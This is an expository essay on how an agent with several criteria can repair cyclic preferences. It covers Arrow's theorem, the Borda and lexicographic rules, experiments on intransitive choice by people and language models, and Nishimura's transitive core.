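# Can an agent with several criteria repair its cyclic preferences without letting one criterion dominate?

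## Criteria, cycles and the conditions on a repair rule

An agent that judges its options by several criteria must combine those judgments into one preference, much as a voting rule combines voters' rankings of candidates. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting can put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, even when every voter's ranking is consistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options must give up at least one of a short list of properties that each look harmless on their own. Social choice theory, the field that grew up around Arrow's result, mostly concerns groups of people, but its mathematics does not require this. *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, 2008) moves from elections to individual decisions by replacing "voter" with "criterion"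 and "candidate" with "action".

Take someone with three job offers, A, B and C, who cares about pay, about how interesting the work is, and about location.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interest | B | C | A |
| Location | C | A | B |

Such a list of each criterion's ranking of all the options is called a profile. The obvious way to combine the three rankings is pairwise majority, which places one offer above another if more criteria favour the first than the second. A beats B on pay and location, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and location. The job seeker therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same profile, but with voters instead of criteria.

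Cyclic preferences can make a choice depend on the arbitrary order in which the options are compared. If the job seeker compares A with B and then the winner with C, the job seeker chooses C. Starting with A and C leads to B, and starting with B and C leads to A. Cyclic preferences can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who has cyclic preferences over three contracts and pays a dean $20 for each swap to a preferred one. After three swaps, the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. Philosophers dispute how much this proves. Gustafsson grants that an agent with foresight would refuse some of the dean's trades, but constructs other sequences of offers in which foresight doesn't protect the agent. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that even under a revised version of the argument,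 an agent can escape exploitation while keeping the cycle.

A repair rule is any rule that outputs a transitive preference, that is, one without cycles. Some repair rules take only the cyclic preference as input, with no information about where its comparisons came from. Voting theorists have devised many procedures that work from the majority relation in this way. One of them, in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022), deletes (roughly) the strict comparisons that lie on a cycle. When all three jobs are available, it deletes all three comparisons and treats the jobs as tied.

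Other rules use the profile, which helps because very different profiles can produce the same cycle. Suppose the job seeker had five criteria, of which two rank the offers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Pairwise majority yields the same cycle as before, but B now beats C by four criteria to one, while the other two comparisons hold only by three to two. A rule that uses the profile can keep the strong comparison and give up a weak one, whereas a rule that uses only the cycle has to treat this case the same as the original.

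### The conditions

Arrow's conditions apply to rules that work from the profile. Two of them concern the output. One is transitivity, which means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Pairwise majority violates this on the job offers, and it would do so even without a full circle of strict preferences. If only interest and location count, A and B tie, with one criterion on each side, and so do B and C, but both criteria put C above A. So A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, but A is worse than C. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, count this as a cycle too, because at least one of its links is strict. Using that definition, they prove that a preference that compares every pair is intransitive exactly when it contains a cycle.

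The output must also be complete, meaning that for any two options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them as equally good. Without this condition, a rule could avoid cycles by ranking one offer above another only when all the criteria agree, and otherwise making no comparison. In the job example, that rule would compare none of the three offers, because the criteria disagree about every pair.

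Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for every logically possible profile. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so with three criteria the rule must handle 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, profiles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow imposed this condition because people look for a rule before they know what the preferences will be. The job seeker is in that position when deciding how to weigh pay against location before any offers have arrived. Someone who knows in advance that certain profiles cannot occur can reasonably require the rule to work only for the others.

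Pairwise majority may produce cycles in only a few profiles. With three options, three criteria and no ties, 12 of the 216 possible profiles give a cycle. But the share rises quickly as the number of options and criteria grows. Bouyssou and colleagues cite a calculation for 25 voters and 11 candidates in which the chance that no candidate beats all the others is about one half. The calculation treats all rankings as equally probable, which they call questionable. That assumption would be at least as questionable for criteria such as pay and location, which are often correlated, positively or negatively.

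Unanimity requires the result to rank one option above another whenever every criterion does. One natural way of coping with cycles violates even this seemingly weak condition. Suppose a job seeker has four offers, ranked from best to worst as B, A, D, C on pay, C, B, A, D on interest, and A, D, C, B on location. The job seeker goes through them in alphabetical order, each time keeping whichever wins on more criteria. B beats A, C beats B, and D beats C, so the job seeker signs for D, even though A is better than D on all three criteria. The example comes from Bouyssou and colleagues, who point out that parliaments commonly vote on amendments in this sequential way.

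Independence (in full, "independence of irrelevant alternatives") requires that how the result ranks A and B depend only on how the criteria rank A and B. The condition compares one profile with another. If the rankings of the three offers change to B, A, C for pay, C, A, B for interest and B, C, A for location, pay still favours A over C, and interest and location still favour C over A. Only the position of B relative to the other two has changed, so independence requires the result to rank A and C as it did before. Pairwise majority satisfies this requirement because it puts C above A in both profiles, although in the new profile its comparisons form a ranking without a cycle, with B first, C second and A third.

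The last condition excludes dictatorship. A criterion is a dictator if its strict preferences prevail in every admissible profile, whatever the other criteria favour. If pay and interest both rank the jobs A, B, C and location ranks them C, B, A, pairwise majority returns A, B, C, which is the same as the ranking by pay. Pay is still not a dictator, because there are other profiles in which pay favours A over B, interest and location favour B over A, and B comes out ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Aanund Hylland made the same point about elections, that nothing need be wrong with a process in which one person happens to be on the winning side of every issue. A single decision therefore can't establish that a criterion is a dictator, because that depends on what the rule would have returned had the rankings been different.

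Even across profiles, Arrow's definition of a dictator requires only that the result always agree with one criterion, whether or not that criterion influenced it. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who always adopts the preferences of whichever of his two colleagues sits closer. Under majority voting he always wins, so he counts as a dictator, though he leads nobody. Similarly, if a job seeker's third criterion were the opinion of a friend who always echoes either the ranking by pay or the ranking by interest, the friend's ranking would prevail in every profile that could arise. Both examples depend on a restricted domain. When every profile is admissible, a dictator has to prevail even where all the other criteria give the opposite ranking, which brings the word much closer to its ordinary meaning. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which concerns benchmarks that rank AI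 models on several metrics, also uses the non-dictatorship condition this way, to exclude a single metric that always determines the overall ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, at least two. Then any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence, and always returns a complete and transitive preference, has a dictator.

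Later writers settled on that form. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), derived unanimity from independence and two other requirements rather than assuming it. An option could never lose ground by rising in the individual rankings, and no comparison could be fixed in advance regardless of what anyone preferred. The minimum of three options is essential because two options cannot form a cycle, and pairwise majority then meets every condition.

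Livson and Prokopenko state the theorem in a form that shows its connection to Condorcet's discovery. Any rule that compares every pair, has no dictator, and satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence must return a cycle for some profile. They also prove the stronger result that for some profile the cycle includes all the options, however many there are, so no option ranks first or last.

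The theorem rules out any general policy for ranking offers that satisfies all the conditions for every profile, however pay, interest and location line up. The job seeker can still rank A, B and C in a particular case, and there are thirteen possible rankings if ties count. The theorem also covers two-stage procedures. If an agent first applies pairwise majority and then removes any cycle by looking only at the cycle, the two steps together form a rule from profiles to rankings, and that combined rule must break one of the conditions.

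### Three standard rules

Pairwise majority satisfies every condition except transitivity. The two other rules that come up most often always produce a transitive result, but each violates a different condition.

The lexicographic rule puts the criteria in a fixed order. The first criterion decides, the second breaks its ties, and the third breaks any that remain. If pay comes first, the job offers rank A, B, C. If A and B paid the same, interest would decide between them and B would move ahead. The rule works for every profile, never produces a cycle and respects unanimity. It also satisfies independence, because it ranks any two offers using only the criteria's rankings of those two. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore have a dictator, which is the first criterion. That criterion counts as a dictator even though the others can break its ties, because Arrow's definition covers only the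 dictator's strict preferences. Arrow expected a dictator who is indifferent between two options to leave the choice to others.

On the original three offers, ranking by pay overturns only one majority, the preference for C over A, and any strict ranking of A, B and C has to overturn at least one of the three majorities in the cycle. But if interest and location both ranked the offers C, B, A, the same rule would go against a two-to-one majority on every pair.

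The Borda count gives each option points for its position in each criterion's ranking and orders the options by their totals. With three job offers, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Each offer has one first place, one second and one last, so all three tie on 3 points. This removes the cycle without letting any criterion dominate, but the tie doesn't help the job seeker choose. The rule gives a complete and transitive ordering for every profile because it ranks options by a number. It also respects unanimity, since an option ranked above another by every criterion gets more points from each. The rule has no dictator, so the condition it fails must be independence.

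For example, suppose two of three criteria rank four offers A, B, D, E, and the third ranks them B, D, E, A. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B leads A by 7 (2 + 2 + 3) to 6 (3 + 3 + 0). D and E, which scored only 4 and 1, are then withdrawn. A first place is now worth one point and a second place none, so A beats B by 2 to 1.

Removing offers differs from the operation in the definition of independence, which holds the options fixed and varies the rankings. Arrow conflated the two. He motivated the condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close, and critics have objected that the voters' preferences may not have changed in such a case. The Borda count also fails independence as defined. If all four offers remain and the third criterion changes its ranking from B, D, E, A to B, A, D, E, then A has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points and B still has 7. A overtakes B even though no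 criterion has reversed its ranking of the two.

Bouyssou and colleagues give an example of the same form and think the defect is more serious for individual decisions than for elections. An election usually has an official list of candidates, but someone choosing between jobs, or an analyst preparing a decision for a company, has to draw up the list, and it is seldom clear which half-serious possibilities belong on it. Under the Borda count, the choice of which possibilities to include can determine which of the two leading options wins.

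Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, takes the opposite view of this behaviour. He argues that independence is too strong a condition because the position of a third option carries information about strength of preference. An observer may know how someone ranks three options but not how much they value each, and have no prior reason to treat any option differently. That observer should expect two options to be further apart in value when the third is ranked between them, because the gap between the highest and lowest values is always larger than the gap between neighbours. In the example above, the third criterion at first ranked D and E between B and A, which is some evidence that A was far behind B on that criterion. After the change, it ranked nothing between them. A rule that responds to this difference uses evidence that independence would require it to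 ignore.

Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. It requires the same verdict on two options in two profiles only when each individual ranks them in the same order, with the same number of other options between them, in both profiles. He proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition, unrestricted domain and four other requirements he considers mild: equal treatment of individuals, equal treatment of options, a positive response when an option rises in someone's ranking, and a form of consistency when separate groups merge. Equal treatment of individuals is hard to object to when they are voters, but when they are criteria it means that swapping the ranking by pay with the ranking by location may never change the outcome. A job seeker with a family to support could well reject that.

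## Students choosing a partner: do several criteria produce cycles?

The mathematician Kenneth May gave real people a choice with the same structure as the fictional job seeker's. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory, which requires transitive preferences, fails to describe many actual choices even approximately. Part of his evidence came from 62 college students who chose between hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) give the descriptions of the three partners in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*

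| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Intelligence, looks and wealth rank the candidates the same way pay, interest and location ranked the job offers. The students compared each pair of candidates once. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, all choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The other 45 gave transitive answers, and 21 of those ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

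The number of cycles proves little by itself. Two of the eight possible ways to answer the three questions are cycles, so if 62 students answered by tossing coins, an average of 15.5 would produce cycles. But May's 17 cycles all ran in the same direction, and the chance that 17 random cycles would all run in that direction is 1 in 131,072.

Pairwise majority gives a cycle in that same direction, and May concluded that the 17 students were choosing whichever candidate was better on more criteria. But the figures would be similar if each student had picked one criterion at random for each comparison and followed it. Each choice in May's cycle is favoured by two of the three criteria, so it would have a probability of two thirds. About 18 of the 62 students would then produce May's cycle (a probability of 8/27), compared with the 17 he found, and about two would produce the reverse cycle (1/27),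 where he found none. His results are good evidence that having several criteria led to the cycles, but they don't establish that anyone was counting criteria. Random switching can't fully explain the results either, because it would lead only about nine students to rank the candidates by intelligence, and 21 did.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that May ran the experiment informally, and that most of his students evidently didn't find majority rule compelling. They think majority rule becomes more tempting as the number of criteria grows. If one option beats another on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, it's hard to deny that the first is better. Yet preferring the option that wins on eleven criteria can still produce a cycle once there are twelve options. This happens if the first criterion ranks them from 1 (best) to 12, the second ranks them from 2 to 12 and then 1, the third ranks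 them from 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2, and so on. Each option then beats the next on eleven criteria, and option 12 beats option 1 on eleven.

### Cycles from ignoring small differences

Two criteria are enough for a cycle if small differences don't count. Suppose an employer cares mainly about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by three points or less, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the one with more experience. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example with three applicants. The first has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience, the second has an IQ of 117 and three years, and the third has an IQ of 120 and no experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence.

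This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. Without the threshold, it would be the ordinary lexicographic rule, which never produces a cycle. With the threshold, intelligence scores of 115 and 117 tie, as do 117 and 120, but 120 ranks above 115, so intelligence no longer ranks the applicants transitively. Arrow's theorem assumes that every criterion ranks the options transitively, so it does not cover this kind of cycle.

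Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who choose this way. He built five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose by prize between adjacent gambles in the series, and by chance of winning between gambles that were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices tended to follow this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

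People don't always choose the same way twice, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight students violated transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80%, and the fourth over the fifth 85%, but chose the first over the fifth only 15% of the time.

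In Tversky's second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Of 36 students, 15 passed the screening. Those 15 chose intransitively in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% expected if their preferences were transitive but they chose inconsistently. None of them had realised that their preferences were intransitive. One said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when Tversky explained the semiorder, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

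Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, and his main figures can't be used to estimate how common they are because he screened the participants. A smaller comparison with 36 new, unscreened students is more useful. Thirteen showed the predicted pattern on the original gambles. Only six did when Tversky widened the steps in probability, and eight did when he narrowed the steps in the prize. The frequency of cycles depends a lot on how the options are spaced, so no single figure can describe it.

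Tversky also proved a theorem that helps explain both his cycles and May's. Suppose someone compares two options by converting their difference on each criterion into an advantage or disadvantage and adding these up. If a difference twice as large always counts twice as much, each option in effect gets a total score, and cycles are impossible. With three or more criteria, any other continuous conversion in which larger differences count for more produces a cycle among some possible options. Two extreme cases are pairwise majority, which counts an advantage the same however large it is, and the semiorder, which ignores small differences. Someone who adds up advantages this way can avoid cycles only by trading the criteria off at fixed rates, such as so much pay for so much interest, and rankings alone don't contain those rates.

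### One cyclic preference or several rankings in turn?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that data like Tversky's show cyclic preferences. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week. The student offers her two meeting places each time, and she picks the one closer to where she has been teaching, which is a different building each day. Ranking the places by distance from each building gives the same profile as the job offers, so over many meetings she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. As in Condorcet's paradox, but with days instead of voters, her preferences are cyclic by Tversky's standard even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

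Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person's choices could all come from transitive rankings without ties, where the ranking can change from one choice to the next. Any such ranking that puts A over B and B over C also puts A over C. So if the choices do come from such rankings, the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of choosing B over C, minus that of choosing A over C, can't be more than 1. The professor just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, would fail with a total of 1.1, despite meeting Tversky's standard.

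When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six had choice frequencies outside the limits, but only one by a statistically significant amount. The student with the 15% figure above also chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time and the third over the fifth 60%. The total, 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, is over the limit, but not by enough to rule out chance with 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people, including May's. Twelve fell outside the limits. Four of those did so significantly, which is about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Only one student failed the test significantly, on two of the three sets.

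Other reanalyses reached different conclusions about the same eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistics in 1985 and found only one significant violation, even by his own standard. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods and supported Tversky's conclusion, but they didn't consider that a person's ranking might vary from choice to choice.

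A more basic problem is that someone can pass the new test without ever having a transitive preference. A person who held a cyclic preference half the time and its reverse the other half would choose each option in a pair equally often, and would pass easily. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also fit the data, but they favour transitive rankings because that hypothesis is simple and restrictive and fits nearly all the data they examined. There is also some evidence that cycles are more stable than they would be if rankings shifted at random. *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018) cites Humphrey's finding that cyclic preferences persisted when people faced the same three options again.

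If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, many people whose preferences seem cyclic have no cycle to repair, because they are switching between several consistent rankings. The professor chooses entirely by one ranking each day, but no ranking dominates over the term because the professor switches between them.

### Language models as choosers

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked the same question about language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of items in four tasks. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car would hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

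In nearly all combinations of model and task, a single ranking with random noise couldn't account for the choices, and inconsistencies remained when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. This fits the idea that a model switches between competing values, but the same method also found several rankings behind answers to factual questions. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of US cities, two of its inferred rankings placed Denver third, and the one with the most weight placed it 41st. Population was the only criterion, so competing criteria can't explain the difference. Chawla and colleagues attribute it to persistent confusion about particular cities.

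Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found much less support for mixtures in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for example one of loyalty or one of sanctity. Varying the severity of the violations and the order of presentation gave 60 sets of choices. By Tversky's standard, 36 fitted a single ranking, but only 13 fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Much of the inconsistency in these models may therefore come from the order of presentation rather than from conflict between values. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may also have made them less consistent.

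Averaging each model's answers over all its sets made four of the five models look transitive. So pooling choices can hide inconsistency, or create the appearance of it, as in the professor's case.

### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

People who regard a cycle as a mistake should want to remove it once they notice it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this using lotteries with real money. Participants first said whether they wanted various rules to choose for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Averaged over transitivity and five other standard principles, about 85% of participants wanted the rule. Only about 10% accepted reversed versions, such as one that would give them C rather than A.

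The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke rules they had endorsed. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. These figures combine all six rules, so they don't show how often people remove cycles.

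Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the standard ones look more attractive. They left out the reversed rules and let participants reconsider all their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. They also used lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. About 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning that participants kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

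Regret can produce a cycle with the same structure as May's. In an example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit, the payoffs of three gambles depend on which of three equally likely events occurs. Gamble A pays $100, $200 or $300, B pays $300, $100 or $200, and C pays $200, $300 or $100. Someone who would rather come out $100 ahead in two of the events than $200 ahead in one will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The three events serve as the criteria, and each gamble beats the next on two of them.

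Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that were likely to provoke violations, so their 70% can't be taken as a rate for choices in general. But many participants who had made cyclic choices kept them when shown all their choices relating to transitivity together, which is evidence against the idea that cycles come only from rankings that shift between choices.

Neither experiment shows whether people who do remove a cycle fall back on one criterion, because people may judge lotteries by criteria that the experimenters never see. May's experiment comes closer, since 21 students ranked the partners in order of intelligence, but they may have considered the other criteria too. As with pay and the job offers, the ranking by intelligence reverses only one choice in May's cycle, C over A. The ranking by looks reverses only A over B, and the ranking by wealth only B over C. Anyone who repairs this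 cycle by changing a single choice will therefore agree completely with one criterion, even after weighing all three. Bar-Hillel and Margalit likewise allow that some of May's transitive students were trading the criteria off against each other. An experimenter could test this by making C steadily richer and better looking, since a student who was weighing all three criteria would eventually switch from A to C, while one who cared only about intelligence never would.

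## Repairing a cycle without going back to the criteria

People whose choices form a cycle can't always say what produced it, and other people usually know even less. Suppose a career adviser learns that the job seeker prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but nothing about pay, interest or location. The adviser has to look for a transitive preference using those three comparisons alone.

### Why independence preserves the cycle

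No rule can repair cycles without going back to the criteria and also meet two modest conditions. One is that the rule leaves a preference unchanged if it is already transitive. The other is independence, which here means that how the result compares any two options depends only on how the original preference compares them. The job seeker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with the transitive ranking A, B, C also prefers A to B, and the rule leaves that ranking unchanged, so by independence it must keep A over B for the job seeker too. It must keep B over C for the same reason, and C over A because the transitive ranking C, A, B contains that comparison. The rule therefore returns the original cycle.

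The rule takes no criteria as input, so it cannot let one criterion decide, as Arrow's theorem for profiles allows. Allowing incomplete results doesn't help either, since the rule must keep every comparison. A cycle cannot be detected from any single pair of options. As Livson and Prokopenko note, a preference that compares every pair is transitive exactly when it is transitive on every three options. A rule therefore has to check three options at a time to find a cycle, but independence prevents it from using the result.

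A rule can satisfy independence if it violates the other condition. It could rank all options as equally good, or always put C last and order A and B by the job seeker's preference between them. Such rules never return a cycle, but they also change some preferences that were already consistent.

Knowing the individual rankings doesn't always help. Suppose all of an agent's sub-agents compare job applicants by the rule with the three-point IQ threshold, and all arrive at the same cycle. Unanimity then requires the combined ranking to include the whole cycle, so it can't be transitive, even if the method of aggregation violates independence or allows a dictator. If even one sub-agent had a transitive ranking, the agent could at least adopt that ranking whole, since it can't contradict anything on which all the sub-agents agree.

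### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, develops a rule for the adviser's problem. The rule leaves transitive preferences unchanged but gives up independence. Nishimura assumes that a person has a complete and transitive true preference but sometimes chooses by mistake, so the person's choices may form cycles. An observer sees the person's choice from every pair of options and uses the rule to make a best guess at the true preference. The guess must be transitive, but it may leave options unranked where the choices conflict too much.

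The rule tests each comparison against every third option. Suppose the person finds A at least as good as B. A third option C conflicts with this if the person also finds B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A, with at least one of these two preferences strict. The transitive core keeps the comparison if no third option conflicts with it. In symbols, with ≽ for "at least as good as", the core ranks x at least as high as y exactly when, for every option z,

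z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

The core ranks none of the three offers in the job seeker's cycle. C conflicts with the preference for A over B, because the job seeker prefers B to C and C to A, and the other two comparisons fail in the same way. If the job seeker prefers a fourth offer, D, to each of these three, the core ranks D first and leaves the others unranked among themselves. No third offer can conflict with the preference for D over A, B or C, because no other offer is as good as D. The adviser can then recommend D without resolving the cycle, but has nothing to recommend if D is withdrawn.

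Nishimura derives the core from six axioms. Prudence allows the result to rank A at least as high as B only if the person's preference does. The principle of revealed preferences requires the result to keep every comparison that isn't part of a cycle. Together, these two axioms leave transitive preferences unchanged. Neutrality means that the names of the options make no difference, and the inverse axiom means that reversing the whole preference reverses the result.

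The two remaining axioms concern how many options the observer has seen. Downward consistency requires that if the rule keeps a comparison when the observer has seen choices among many options, it also keeps that comparison when the observer has seen only some of those options, because removing options can't create new cycles. Upward consistency requires that if the rule keeps A over B in every set of three options containing both, it also keeps A over B when it considers all the options together.

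The core is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms. Nishimura first shows that the result for any number of options follows from the results for sets of three. A transitive set of three stays unchanged. If the three form a strict cycle, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same cycle, so by neutrality the rule must keep all three links or none. Keeping all three would, by transitivity, make B at least as good as A (through C). This would violate prudence because the person strictly prefers A to B, so the rule must keep none. Two other cyclic patterns contain ties. The proof for these also needs the inverse axiom, and for one of them it needs a fourth option for comparison.

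The consistency axioms are weaker than Arrow's independence. When A and B are the only options, there is no cycle, so the preference for A over B stands. Independence would require it to stand in every larger set of options too. Downward consistency carries preferences only from larger sets to smaller ones, and upward consistency applies only if the preference still stands when any third option is added. The core can therefore keep A over B in one preference and drop it in another, even though the person compares A and B the same way in both. But because of prudence, the core can never reverse a strict preference.

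Voting theorists have defended a similar weakening of independence. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, consider rules that treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and always leave at least one candidate undefeated. If three majorities of equal size form a perfectly symmetric cycle, A can't defeat B under such a rule, because B would then also defeat C, and C would defeat A, leaving no candidate undefeated. In another election, A might beat B by the same margin with no cycle, and then A's victory should count. Ding and colleagues therefore replace independence with a condition that carries a verdict from one election to another only if the cycles involving the two candidates are no stronger in the second. This is close to downward consistency, although Nishimura started from the mistakes of one person. Ding and colleagues also require a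 rule to keep any majority preference that lies on no cycle, which matches Nishimura's second axiom. Two separate inquiries reached these similar conditions, which is some evidence that the conditions are natural.

### What the core recovers, and what it loses

The core works best on cycles that come from ignoring small differences. If the employer with the three-point IQ threshold compares the applicants on intelligence alone, the core ranks them 120, 117, 115. It puts 120 above 117 because 120 beats 115, while 117 only ties with 115. Nishimura proves more generally that the core recovers the underlying order exactly if a person treats differences in value up to some threshold as ties and the options vary continuously over a range more than twice the threshold.

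But the employer used experience to break ties in intelligence, and the resulting preference is a strict cycle, so the core ranks nobody. The employer could go back and apply the core to intelligence before combining it with experience. This gives a complete ranking but leaves no ties for experience to break, so intelligence dominates.

The core can also discard many comparisons because of one odd choice. In an example based on one of Nishimura's, a person ranks ten options consistently from first to tenth, except that they prefer the tenth to the first. Every comparison lies on some cycle, so a rule that deleted all such comparisons would leave none. The core keeps the 28 comparisons among the second to ninth options and drops the 17 that involve the first or the tenth. Nishimura counts this in the core's favour. But the preference for the tenth option over the first looks like a single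 slip, and reversing it would restore the full ranking. Prudence rules out that reversal, and the core leaves the first option unranked against all the others.

The agent still has to choose something. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) suggests a procedure for an agent with two preferences, one transitive but incomplete and the other complete but possibly cyclic. The agent first discards any option that the transitive preference ranks below another. The agent then finds the smallest group of remaining options whose members all beat every remaining option outside it according to the complete preference, and may choose anything in that group. With the core as the transitive preference, the first, second and tenth options remain after the first step. They form a cycle, so all three also remain after the second. The agent may therefore choose the tenth option, which loses to eight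 of the other nine.

*The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) defines the core by which comparisons a person is sure about, rather than by mistakes. If someone is sure that A is at least as good as B, and finds B at least as good as C with less confidence, they should still find A at least as good as C. The same should hold if the sure comparison is the one between B and C. The transitive core is the largest set of comparisons that fits with the whole preference in this way. Defining it as the largest transitive part of the preference would not be enough, because there can be more than one. In the job seeker's cycle, each comparison is transitive by itself but no two are transitive together, so there are three equally large candidates.

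On Nishimura's interpretation, the job seeker has a true ranking that the adviser can't find, but on the second interpretation there may be no true ranking. The second fits Herweg and colleagues' participants better, since many of them kept their cyclic choices after reviewing them. The second definition also works for someone who hasn't compared every pair, whereas Nishimura shows that no rule satisfies all six axioms for such incomplete preferences.

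### Cycles made by majority voting

Nishimura also applies the core to majority voting, and notes that the voters could also be attributes by which one person judges the options. In one of the examples, restated here for job offers, pay ranks four offers A, B, C, D, interest ranks them D, A, B, C, and location ranks them C, D, A, B. A beats B on all three criteria. The other five majorities are two to one, with A and B beating C, C beating D, and D beating A and B. The core keeps only A over B, the one unanimous comparison, even though it doesn't use the sizes of the majorities.

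Nishimura proves that the core of a majority preference always keeps unanimous comparisons. If every criterion ranks A above B, then each criterion that ranks B above C also ranks A above C, so A does at least as well against C as B does. No third offer can therefore conflict with ranking A above B. The core would thus have ranked A above D for the job seeker who went through four offers in alphabetical order and accepted D.

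The core can keep narrow majorities as well. If one option beats every other by majority, the core puts it first. If every option in one group beats every option outside it, the core ranks the whole group above the rest.

The core does not always favour an option that never loses. Suppose there are 100 criteria. X is first and Y last on 49 of them, Y is first and X second on 50, and Y is second to last and X last on the remaining one. Y beats X by 51 to 49 and ties with every other option, while X beats every other option by 99 to 1. Under what voting theorists call the exclusive Condorcet principle, the choice should be Y, because it is the only option that nothing beats. The core leaves X and Y unranked, because the other options tie with Y but lose to X. Nishimura thinks this is reasonable, since X is first or second on all but one criterion and Y is last on nearly half of them.

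Pairwise majority followed by the core gives a transitive result for every profile, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must lack completeness or independence. It lacks both. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) discusses a weaker form of independence, under which a rule may drop its verdict that A is better than B when only other comparisons change, but may not reverse it. Majority followed by the core satisfies this condition when the number of criteria is odd and there are no ties. But weakening independence in this way isn't enough on its own. According to a 1987 theorem by Baigent, if there are at least four options, any rule that satisfies the weaker condition, respects unanimity and always gives a complete and transitive result must favour one criterion, in the sense that the result can't rank B above A whenever that criterion ranks A above B. The core avoids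 this by leaving some options unranked.

An agent can fill the gaps with a point system Nishimura describes, which scores each option by how many options it is at least as good as. The scores always agree with the core's comparisons and give a complete ranking. In the example with ten options, the first and second tie for top and the ninth and tenth tie for bottom, which seems a better answer than the core's. But the point system violates prudence. Among the four job offers, D beats two others and C beats only one, so the point system ranks D above C, even though C beats D on two of the three criteria.

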